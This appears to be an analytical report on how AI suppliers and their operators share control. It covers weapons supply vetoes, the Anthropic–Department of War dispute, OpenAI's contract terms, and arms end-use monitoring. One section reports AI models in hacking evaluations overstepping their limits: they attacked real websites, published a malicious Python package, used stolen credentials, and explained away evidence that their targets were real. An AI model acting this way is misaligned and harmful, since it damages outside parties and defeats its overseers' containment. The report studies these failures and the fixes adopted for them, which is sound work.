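The refusals may have reflected different goals rather than errors of the kind in the worked example. The White House was trying to draw Russia into peace talks, while Ukraine wanted to hit the bases from which Russia was attacking it. When the two sides want different things, even a perfectly informed supplier will refuse some uses that the operator thinks are justified, and joint control will block more than 19 percent of such uses. Ukraine responded by relying more on its own long-range weapons, which needed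 no American approval. A supplier that refuses often may therefore lose influence over the operator even if it keeps its veto.

Who holds the veto also matters. In October 2025 the newspaper reported that authority over Storm Shadow strikes had passed from Hegseth to General Alexus Grynkewich, the top American commander in Europe, and that Ukraine had then used the missile against a factory in Russia. President Trump called the report false. The following month, Ukraine announced that it had again fired ATACMS into Russia.

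### A test network with an open door

In the AI incidents of 2026, the supplier and the operator each made a decision that was safe only if the other had done its part. Before Anthropic releases a model, outside firms help it measure how well the model can hack. One of them, Irregular, builds simulated networks in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic switches off its filters for these tests to find out what the model can do without them. That is reasonable if the model can't reach the internet, but in some of Irregular's tests it could, and neither company knew, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

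In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real site and reached a database with several hundred rows. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library of Python code. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In a third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case from January.

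Anthropic had removed its filters because it was relying on isolation run by another company. That left one layer of protection instead of two, so the chance of an accident was the chance that the isolation would fail. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely depended on a single layer of defence.

Checking the results afterwards was a poor substitute for checking the network first. Anthropic initially found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. Reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have given it only a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six. Testing whether the machines could reach an outside website would have exposed the fault before the first run. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also says that monitors face a harder problem, because a permitted attack on a simulated company looks much like a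 forbidden attack on a real one.

Nobody had properly decided on the targets either. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access but didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack, so each model chose. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It changed its mind in September after finding that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. Mythos 5 carried on in many reruns even after researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued when researchers reran it. Suppliers and operators who leave the choice of target to the model therefore can't count on it to notice that the operator has made a mistake.

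Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is closed. They must also state which targets are in scope and use a live monitor that stops any run that goes outside that scope. Under the rules, testers must write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies when the network has been set up wrongly. Irregular has promised to agree each test's set-up with its customers. A person who spoke to Semafor said Irregular has also cut its test models off from the internet entirely until it has a new way of containing them.

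Permanent isolation would make some tests less realistic. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, with the filters again switched off. It specified which networks the models could attack but not how they could use the open internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. An operator that grants internet access deliberately at least knows that it has to monitor that access. The institute's security monitoring detected the activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour, whereas Anthropic did not find the January incident until August.

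The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after it detected the activity. In the Irregular case, a supplier, Anthropic, found the problem and told the operator, Irregular, on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that Meta was affected too and that Irregular still hadn't said how many incidents there had been in total. Each AI company could count only its own cases. When one operator serves several suppliers, it should have to warn all of them as soon as one reports a fault.

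### Written approval for each operation

In August 2026 the US government chose a much stricter rule for private companies that hack foreign criminal groups on its behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) ordered a programme in which vetted American companies can spy on or disrupt those groups' computers. The companies already have the tools, and the government gives them legal permission, without which this work could be a crime.

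A company proposes an operation, perhaps using information from a bank or a city government that has hired it. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposal, and the company can't act until it has their written approval and direction. The directors may not approve any operation likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If the company finds that it has gone beyond the approved plan, for instance by entering a computer in the United States, it has to stop and notify the government immediately. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would forfeit if it broke its contract. They will also review each company's place in the programme at least once a year.

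This is joint control, since the government can refuse any operation and the company need not propose one. The protection added by the government's consent depends on where officials get their information. If they know only what is in the company's proposal, they may approve the wrong target for the same reason the company chose it. The memorandum reduces this risk by requiring checks with other agencies, including the intelligence services, which may know that a server belongs to someone else. But it also requires officials to presume that a criminal group is independent of any foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If that presumption is wrong, the company and the government could both approve an attack on another state's hackers.

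Officials will also be under pressure to approve quickly, because criminals can move to new servers while a proposal waits. The memorandum calls for standard templates and automation where appropriate. These could free officials to study difficult cases or could turn the second consent into a formality, as happens when principals are overloaded in Aghion and Tirole's theory.

AI agents make it harder to say what officials have approved. The legal analysis published by Mondaq warns that an agent might exceed the targets, methods, duration or effects in an approved plan. One written approval could cover thousands of choices the agent makes on its own. The duty to stop helps only if the company notices a problem. If the company uses a model on an AI supplier's servers, the supplier's filters are in effect a third veto. At the error rates above, requiring three independent consents would block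 27.1 percent of justified operations.

It is too early to judge the programme by its results. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the memorandum lacked details that would determine whether it worked. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that in mid-October the government was still preparing to staff the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

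### Should suppliers govern release and operators govern actions?

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) proposes a simpler division. The supplier should decide whether to release a dangerous capability, because it sees the evidence of danger first. The operator should decide whether a particular action goes ahead, because it knows the local facts and has to answer for the result. When an action carries both kinds of risk, Wang recommends dual control.

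The case for letting operators decide is convincing in ordinary business. If an AI agent tries to change a company's payment system, the supplier sees only a command. The company knows whether the change could stop it from taking payments, whether it can reverse the change, and who may approve it. A supplier that made the decision would not bear most of the consequences. Wang accepts that some operators will govern themselves badly, but argues that suppliers should respond by setting minimum safeguards, since no universal rule can determine whether a particular disclosure by a hospital is proper.

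Wang's argument for trusting the operator, that it bears the consequences, is weaker when they fall on outsiders. It doesn't apply to the malicious package Mythos 5 published, which harmed companies that had no part in the test, and it wouldn't apply to a utility's leaked exploit. The supplier doesn't bear most of the consequences either, although it may suffer if customers or governments blame it. Unless the law makes the supplier or the operator pay for harm to outsiders, neither has enough reason to be careful about it.

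The categories of release and action also leave out many of the necessary decisions. Switching off the filters for a test is partly a release decision, and keeping the test network closed is neither a release nor an action in the usual sense. In the Irregular incidents, the failure lay in the connection between these two decisions. Wang's third category, dual control, would cover many uses of a dangerous capability, so the supplier and operator would still have to agree who answers requests, how quickly, and on what grounds either may refuse.

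Wang's evidence comes mainly from official guidance in five jurisdictions and from surveys of companies. It shows that governments usually give operators some responsibility, and that many technology executives answer for AI systems they don't fully control. It doesn't show that operators make fewer mistakes when they have the final say. Wang also acknowledges being closer to one of the schemes the paper compares. The paper favours that scheme, and Wang's earlier work helped to develop it.

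That scheme would attach a record to each action, showing what the operator proposed, which assumptions it relied on, who approved it and what happened. These records would be useful whoever has the final say. If Anthropic and Irregular had needed to record who confirmed that the test network was closed, they could have discovered before the first run that nobody had confirmed it.

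## Setting limits on use that the operator will accept

A supplier that can't approve each use can still rule out some uses in advance. For example, to stop a water utility from running exploits on machines it doesn't own, the supplier can forbid this in the contract, train the model to refuse, or add software that blocks such requests.

| Kind of limit | Who can change it | Who can check it | In an emergency |
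|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Both parties, by agreement | The operator knows what it did. The supplier knows only if it can see the use or somebody reports it. | The operator can break the term at once and argue about it later. |
| Trained refusal | The supplier, by training a new model, or anyone who holds the weights and can retrain them | Either party, by trying requests, though no test covers every case | Nobody can lift it quickly. |
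| Software block | Whoever runs the software | Whoever runs the software, from its records. The other party can try requests. | Whoever runs it can lift it in minutes, if somebody answers the call. |

Anthropic's commercial models have all three, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, relies only on training and the contract. The software around it scores the risk of each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If the model doesn't refuse a forbidden request, only the customer's promise prevents the use.

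A contract term is the easiest limit for an honest operator to accept, because it can be precise and never stops the tool at a bad moment, but it is also the easiest for a dishonest operator to ignore. A trained refusal stays with the model, even on a closed network, but it often blocks requests it should allow. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. A software block is easier to adjust than training, but whoever runs it can interrupt the operator's work without warning.

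### Why operators fear being overruled

An operator usually has to spend money on a tool before getting much out of it. If the supplier can later cut off the operator, overrule it or demand better terms, the operator may lose what it spent. Economists call this hold-up. An operator that expects hold-up will invest less or look for another supplier.

Suppose a city water utility can spend $10,000 on basic use of a model, which would save it $30,000. It could spend another $50,000 on training staff and rebuilding its procedures around the model, which would save a further $70,000. A rival model would save only 80 percent as much, but the utility is sure of keeping it. The first supplier might withdraw its model after the utility has spent the money and before it has saved anything.

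| Chance of withdrawal | Expected gain from basic use | Expected gain from full use | Gain from full use of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $17,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| 20% | $14,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 30% | $11,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

If the chance of withdrawal is above 20 percent, the utility does better with the weaker model. If there were no rival, it would cut back to basic use once the chance reached about 29 percent.

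A clear and permanent ban does less damage than this uncertainty. If the supplier ruled out uses worth 5 percent of the savings and guaranteed access for everything else, the utility would gain $35,000. It would prefer that ban to a 10 percent chance of losing the model. An operator can therefore reasonably accept a narrow ban and reject a vague one, even if the supplier would rarely enforce the vague one.

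Suppliers face hold-up too. Anthropic built a separate model for national security customers and went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance. It had already done both when its largest military customer asked for different terms.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

That customer was the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

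In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to include the "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

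Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of the department's work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

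On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

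Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the statutes must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court also noted some evidence that Anthropic had profited from refusing, according to the part of the order published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes.

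### What each side had right

Anthropic argued that it knew how its model failed. It told the department that Claude couldn't yet be trusted to carry out lethal autonomous warfare. It also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic stated its limits on both uses openly and was willing to lose the contract over them.

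Anthropic trained the model, so it is well placed to make the claim about weapons, which is a technical judgement. The claim about surveillance is partly a political judgement about what the law should forbid, and Anthropic has no special authority on that. A company can still decline to sell something without such authority, provided the customer can go elsewhere.

The department's case was about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. At a hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle said Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals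 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She added that the software might contain restrictions the government didn't know about.

This is the hold-up problem with lives at stake, since a commander can't sensibly base a plan on a tool that may refuse halfway through. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. If that is accurate, it was a poor arrangement for an emergency, because the company might not answer in time.

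The worry is less convincing for Claude Gov as Anthropic delivered it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department would then test and approve. The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version.

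The department's tests might still miss a refusal, but that danger exists with every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models. The department had good reason to want a supplier with fewer conditions, but much less reason to forbid its contractors to deal with Anthropic at all.

### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fall under the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it. She read this as aimed at covert, hostile acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Her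 ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive. According to the National Law Review, the court held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The court also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a clean break instead of reviewing each use of Claude.

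Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes this warning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

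The courts differ on whether an openly stated limit can make a well-meaning supplier a supply chain risk, but their rulings are compatible on that point because they interpreted different statutes. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive under the statute she was applying.

Lin and Katsas contradict each other on why the department acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements. Katsas found no causal connection between those statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. He had some support, since the department had tolerated years of advocacy on AI safety and had kept negotiating after Anthropic published its views. But Michael's memorandum justifying the designation counts against this reading, because its reasons include Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

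The D.C. Circuit's ruling is a problem for any supplier that wants its limits to work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the court relied on Anthropic's training of the model, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals that the company had since fixed. The National Law Review warns that the same reasoning could cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay. A contract term that the supplier cannot enforce is probably the least likely to provoke a supply chain risk designation, but it also does the least to stop a determined violator.

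Both rulings remain in force. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the measures she reviewed. The designation upheld in Washington still allows the department to remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

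Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. The request was still pending two days later. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed. The D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

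### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes the main clauses, including an amendment of 2 March. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it has protected three exclusions.

| Excluded use | What rests on law and official policy | What the contract adds | Technical means |
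|---|---|---|---|
| Directing autonomous weapons | Human control wherever law, regulation or department policy requires it | A promise to follow those rules, including the testing required by a 2023 directive | The model runs only in the cloud, so the department can't install it on a weapon. |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes | A ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement. | OpenAI runs filters and can update them. |
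| High-stakes automated decisions | Human approval wherever the same rules require it | A promise not to bypass that approval | OpenAI runs filters and can update them. |

OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the department on all of this, but their involvement doesn't establish what they can see inside a classified network.

The contract's wording on weapons is weak because it forbids the model to direct a weapon independently only where another rule already requires human control. If the department relaxes its own policy, the contract adds little. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", but in the clauses OpenAI has published, only the 2023 directive has a date that ties the contract to one version.

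The surveillance clause is stronger, especially on bought data, which the original text didn't mention. But it begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue that it only restates the law. It also covers only intentional surveillance, so it wouldn't address Anthropic's concern that a model might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI's main protection is technical. It keeps full discretion over the filters and can monitor for violations, while Anthropic had neither power with Claude Gov. OpenAI's claim that its exclusions are more enforceable than Anthropic's is therefore plausible, even though Anthropic's applied regardless of what the law allowed. Running the model in the cloud doesn't rule out its use in weapons, since a drone with a data link could presumably take instructions from a server.

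The department rejected Anthropic's exclusions as a veto but then, oddly, accepted a supplier that can block its requests as they arrive. Perhaps it mainly wanted to establish that the law, not a company, sets the limits, or perhaps it expected the filters to block very little. The published clauses don't cover what happens if a filter stops a lawful request. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute, OpenAI's power to update those filters might also count as a way to "manipulate" the product.

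### Terms that both sides could accept

A contract for "all lawful uses" should specify who decides what is lawful. If the operator's lawyers decide alone, the supplier has agreed in advance to whatever they conclude, but if the supplier decides, it has the veto that Hegseth objected to. The parties can avoid much of this dispute by describing banned acts in factual terms. For example, the contract could bar the model from selecting a person as a target unless a named officer approves that target. For everything else, the operator could give the supplier its legal reasoning in writing before it starts a new kind of use.

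Tying the contract to the law on the date of signing protects the supplier if the government later loosens the rules. The operator has to obey any tighter rules anyway, so the contract can require it to follow either the law at signing or the current law, whichever is stricter.

Advance notice of changes would address the department's fear of hidden restrictions in future models. The supplier could list what the new version refuses but the old one accepted, provide test prompts, and keep the old version available for 60 days while the operator tries the new one. The notice should also cover filters, because a supplier can change those without replacing the model. The notice requirement would need an exception for urgent repairs, such as blocking a newly discovered way around the safeguards.

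The supplier could also promise to freeze the version of the model that the operator approved. Claude Gov already worked much like this. Freezing the model means the operator need not fear that it will change during an operation, but any faults will also remain, including mistaken refusals.

A frozen version helps with hold-up if the operator can keep it for a while after the supplier ends the relationship. For the utility that faces a 30 percent chance of withdrawal, a contract that lets it keep the old version long enough to make half of its savings raises its expected savings from $70,000 to $85,000. It then gains $25,000 from full use, more than the $20,000 it would get from the rival, so it stays. The supplier is still just as likely to leave, but leaving does the utility less harm. Under this arrangement the supplier gives up the power to stop a misbehaving operator immediately, so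 it should keep an exception for serious misuse.

In an emergency, the operator should be able to override a limit without calling the supplier first. The contract could let a named officer do this for 24 hours, provided that the officer notifies the supplier at once, keeps a record and accepts a review afterwards. This works for contract terms and for filters that the operator can switch off. It works for trained refusals only if the supplier has prepared a second model without them and the two sides have agreed who can unlock it.

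Some limits should have no emergency override. A ban on mass surveillance would mean little if an officer could suspend it for a day at a time by declaring an emergency. Before signing, the operator has to decide whether it can accept the most important limits even in a severe crisis. If it can't, it should use another tool for the work they rule out.

An outside arbitrator could decide whether a particular use broke the contract. The only remedy OpenAI mentions is termination, which is so drastic that a supplier might tolerate a small breach rather than lose a large customer. An arbitrator could order something milder, such as a correction or a temporary restriction. One with a security clearance could also examine secret evidence. A government is unlikely to let an arbitrator rule on an operation before it happens, so the review would have to come afterwards.

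Arbitration would not have protected Anthropic from the designation, because an arbitrator enforces a contract and Hegseth was using statutory powers that no contract could have taken away. In a dispute with a government, a supplier also has to rely on the courts and on being useful enough that the government still wants a deal. In Anthropic's case, the appeals court ruled nearly seven months after the designation.

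## Checking what recipients do with supplied weapons

After agreeing on limits with an operator, a supplier still has to find out whether the operator keeps to them. The United States faces this problem when it supplies missiles to another country. The recipient promises to use them only for the agreed purpose, to guard them about as well as the American military would, not to pass them on without written consent, and to let American officials check. The Arms Export Control Act requires the government to run a monitoring programme that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients keep these promises.

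### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

The Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs the Golden Sentry program, which covers weapons the US government itself supplies. DSCA's manual chapter *End Use Monitoring* describes two levels of checking. One of these, routine monitoring, applies to everything unless DSCA decides otherwise. American military staff at the embassy look out for misuse when they visit a base for other reasons, and must record an observation at least once a quarter.

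Enhanced monitoring applies to a shorter list of equipment, which in Ukraine has included Stinger missiles, Javelin missiles and night-vision devices. An American inspector normally has to approve the storage site before delivery. Embassy staff then check each item's serial number against a database, first within 90 days of its arrival and then every year.

DSCA also sends its own teams to assess the recipient and the embassy staff. It publishes the schedule well in advance, and embassy staff confirm with the recipient about two weeks before the visit which items the team will inspect at each site. Advance notice weakens the check on security more than it weakens the count of missiles, because a recipient can start locking an unlocked store within two weeks but can't get back a missile it has sold. If intelligence suggests a breach, DSCA can order a quicker check aimed at particular items.

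The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that companies export under licence. Officials may check a buyer before granting the licence, before shipment or after delivery. In the 2025 fiscal year they began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, of which 27 percent were unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most common reason for an unfavourable result, in 55 cases, was that somebody refused to cooperate. The previous year's unfavourable rate was more than a third, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

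These rates don't measure how often exported weapons are diverted. Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to pick out suspicious applications, so they presumably check riskier buyers than average. The regional figures are also based on few cases. The unfavourable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 to 50 percent, but the region accounted for only 4 percent of new checks, or about 16.

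### Where a weapon is and how it was used

A serial-number check shows that a particular missile was in a particular store on a given day. It can reveal theft or resale, because the missile will be missing. But once a soldier has fired the missile, the inspector can't scan it and has to rely on the soldier's unit to report when it was fired and at what. Inspecting a reusable launcher in the store also reveals little about whether the soldier aimed it at a tank or a bus.

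Inventories are just as poor at detecting non-use. A recipient that never takes its missiles out of storage will pass every inventory, even if its army is losing a war because it isn't using them.

The United States chooses items for enhanced monitoring mainly because of the harm they could do if an adversary or terrorists obtained them. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (May 2026) sets out three grounds: sensitive technology that an adversary could learn from, built-in encryption, and a weapon small enough for terrorists to carry and hide. None of them concerns what the recipient might do. Tanks, artillery and ordinary bombs usually get only routine checks, although a government can do far more harm with them than with night-vision devices. The manual does tell embassy staff to keep informed about how recipients use white phosphorus and cluster munitions,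 which carry extra restrictions.

### What auditors found in Ukraine and Israel

By 2 June 2023, Ukraine had received about $1.7 billion worth of items under enhanced monitoring. Inventories were overdue for just over $1 billion worth, or 59 percent, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). The inspector general, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, did not examine whether anyone had stolen or diverted weapons.

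Ukraine had probably fired many of the missiles that were overdue for inventory. It told American staff how many it had used but not which ones, so thousands of used weapons stayed in the database as if they were still in stock, and their inventories became overdue.

The auditors therefore also looked at launchers, which soldiers can reuse. They drew a random sample of 129 Stinger and Javelin launch units that had entered the database before October 2022. By March 2023 nobody had inventoried 121 of them, or 94 percent. This is more worrying than the 59 percent, because a launcher should outlast its missiles. However, Russian forces had presumably destroyed some of the launchers.

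Another sample covered 174 items of all kinds that entered the database between October 2022 and February 2023, as handheld barcode scanners were coming into use. American staff had checked 27 percent before the items reached Ukraine and 9 percent inside the country. Ukrainian forces had checked 42 percent, and nobody had checked the other 22 percent.

The gaps were partly due to a shortage of staff. In March 2023 the responsible office had one American employee and three local staff to cover logistics hubs outside Ukraine that were a long drive apart. Inside Ukraine, American staff could not safely visit the front, and until December 2022 the Pentagon had no procedures for monitoring weapons in a war zone.

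Other reasons were clerical. For 14 months, DSCA staff overlooked an army email listing the serial numbers of Stinger launchers. The database also had the wrong next inventory date for 42 percent of the 174 items, so it could list an item as overdue when it wasn't, or miss one that was. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had reported the same fault in 2019.

The Pentagon's policy office objected that the government could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was complying, and that perfect inventories were not feasible during a war. Both points may be right, but the inventories were too incomplete to support the conclusion that Ukraine was complying.

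The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that by May 2024 the share of items with overdue inventories had fallen from 60 to 12 percent, and their value from $1 billion to $200 million. The total value of monitored items had grown to $2.6 billion. The American armed services had begun sending serial numbers to DSCA before shipping items. Ukraine had begun sending quarterly reports that listed each item as still held, lost or used, and American staff removed the lost and used items from the overdue list.

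Much of this improvement depends on Ukraine's own reports. DSCA lets recipients in some war zones report on themselves, and staff mark such items in the database as "Observed by Partner Nation". A later count by Ukraine found 421 items in its stock that it had reported as lost, destroyed or used. Because Ukraine found the mistake itself, it looks more like confusion than concealment. But a count could not reveal that a soldier had sold a missile and recorded it as fired, because the missile would be missing from stock either way.

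Weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine were harder to track. The database had no inventory data for 30 percent of them, because nobody was responsible for notifying the American staff on both sides of each transfer. The inspector general's later *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025) examines what happens to broken equipment.

Tracking got worse in Israel. In November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). The inspector general attributed the gaps to staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel. The 44 percent figure does not apply to the whole $13.4 billion of aid in the headline.

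The two audits may not have measured exactly the same thing, but they suggest that war alone doesn't explain poor records. In Ukraine, the share of items with up-to-date inventories more than doubled during a year of heavy fighting, once the two governments had agreed on a procedure that didn't require Americans to go to the front.

### How often to inspect

A supplier can't inspect everything, so it has to decide how often to inspect. Suppose the operator gains 2 by breaking the rules but loses 10 if it is inspected while doing so. Each inspection lowers the supplier's payoff by 1 but saves it 15 if there is a breach. Neither side knows what the other will do.

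| | Supplier inspects | Supplier doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Operator complies | Supplier −1, operator 0 | Supplier 0, operator 0 |
| Operator breaches | Supplier −1, operator −8 | Supplier −15, operator +2 |

If the supplier always inspected, the operator would always comply, and the supplier would have no reason to keep inspecting. But if inspections stopped, the operator would breach, and the supplier would have reason to inspect again. In equilibrium, therefore, the supplier inspects at random and the operator breaches at random, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing.

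If the supplier inspects with probability p, the operator expects to gain 2 − 10p from a breach. This is zero when p = 0.2, so the supplier inspects 20 percent of the time. If the operator breaches with probability q, an inspection saves the supplier 15q on average and costs 1. These are equal when q = 1/15, so the operator breaches about 7 percent of the time.

If the penalty doubles to 20, the operator's gain becomes 2 − 20p, and the inspection rate falls to 10 percent. But the breach rate stays at 1/15, because the operator's penalty isn't part of the supplier's calculation. A heavier penalty would at first make the operator more careful. The supplier would then find inspections no longer worthwhile and cut them back until the operator breached as often as before.

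| Change | Inspection rate | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6.7% |
| Penalty is 20 instead of 10 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Inspection costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 20% | 3.3% |
| Inspection saves 30 instead of 15 | 20% | 3.3% |
| Inspection detects only half of breaches | 40% | 13.3% |

The heavier penalty doesn't even save the supplier money. With a penalty of 10, it spends an average of 0.2 on inspections and loses 0.8 to breaches it didn't inspect. With a penalty of 20, it spends 0.1 and loses 0.9. To reduce breaches, it needs cheaper inspections, such as ones using barcode scanners, or inspections that prevent more harm. DSCA aims for the second with criteria that reserve enhanced checks for weapons whose loss would be most damaging.

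The last row of the table matters most for misuse. If an inspection detects a kind of breach less than one time in five, the operator gains from that breach even when the supplier inspects every time. Serial-number checks detect almost no misuse by a recipient that keeps its weapons in the right stores, so doing more of these checks would not deter such misuse.

The result about penalties depends on the supplier being unable to commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it could publicly promise to inspect slightly more than 20 percent of the time, and the operator believed it, the operator would always comply and the supplier's average loss would fall from 1 to about 0.2. Doubling the penalty would halve that loss. A heavy penalty is therefore useful to a supplier that is committed to a fixed inspection rate, as long as it keeps the inspection dates secret.

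A promise of regular inspections is hard to keep, because inspections that never find anything are an obvious target for budget cuts. The US Defense Security Cooperation Agency has committed to annual inventories, but in Ukraine it lacked the staff and access to carry them out.

The result also assumes that both sides know the payoffs and respond to them, that punishment always follows detection, and that punishing the recipient doesn't harm the supplier. Withdrawing aid from an ally usually does harm the supplier. If it lowered the supplier's payoff by 5, catching a breach would leave the supplier only 10 better off, and the breach rate would rise to 10 percent. A heavier penalty can therefore lead to more breaches if it also hurts the supplier, because the supplier has less reason to look for them.

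### Patrols and complaints

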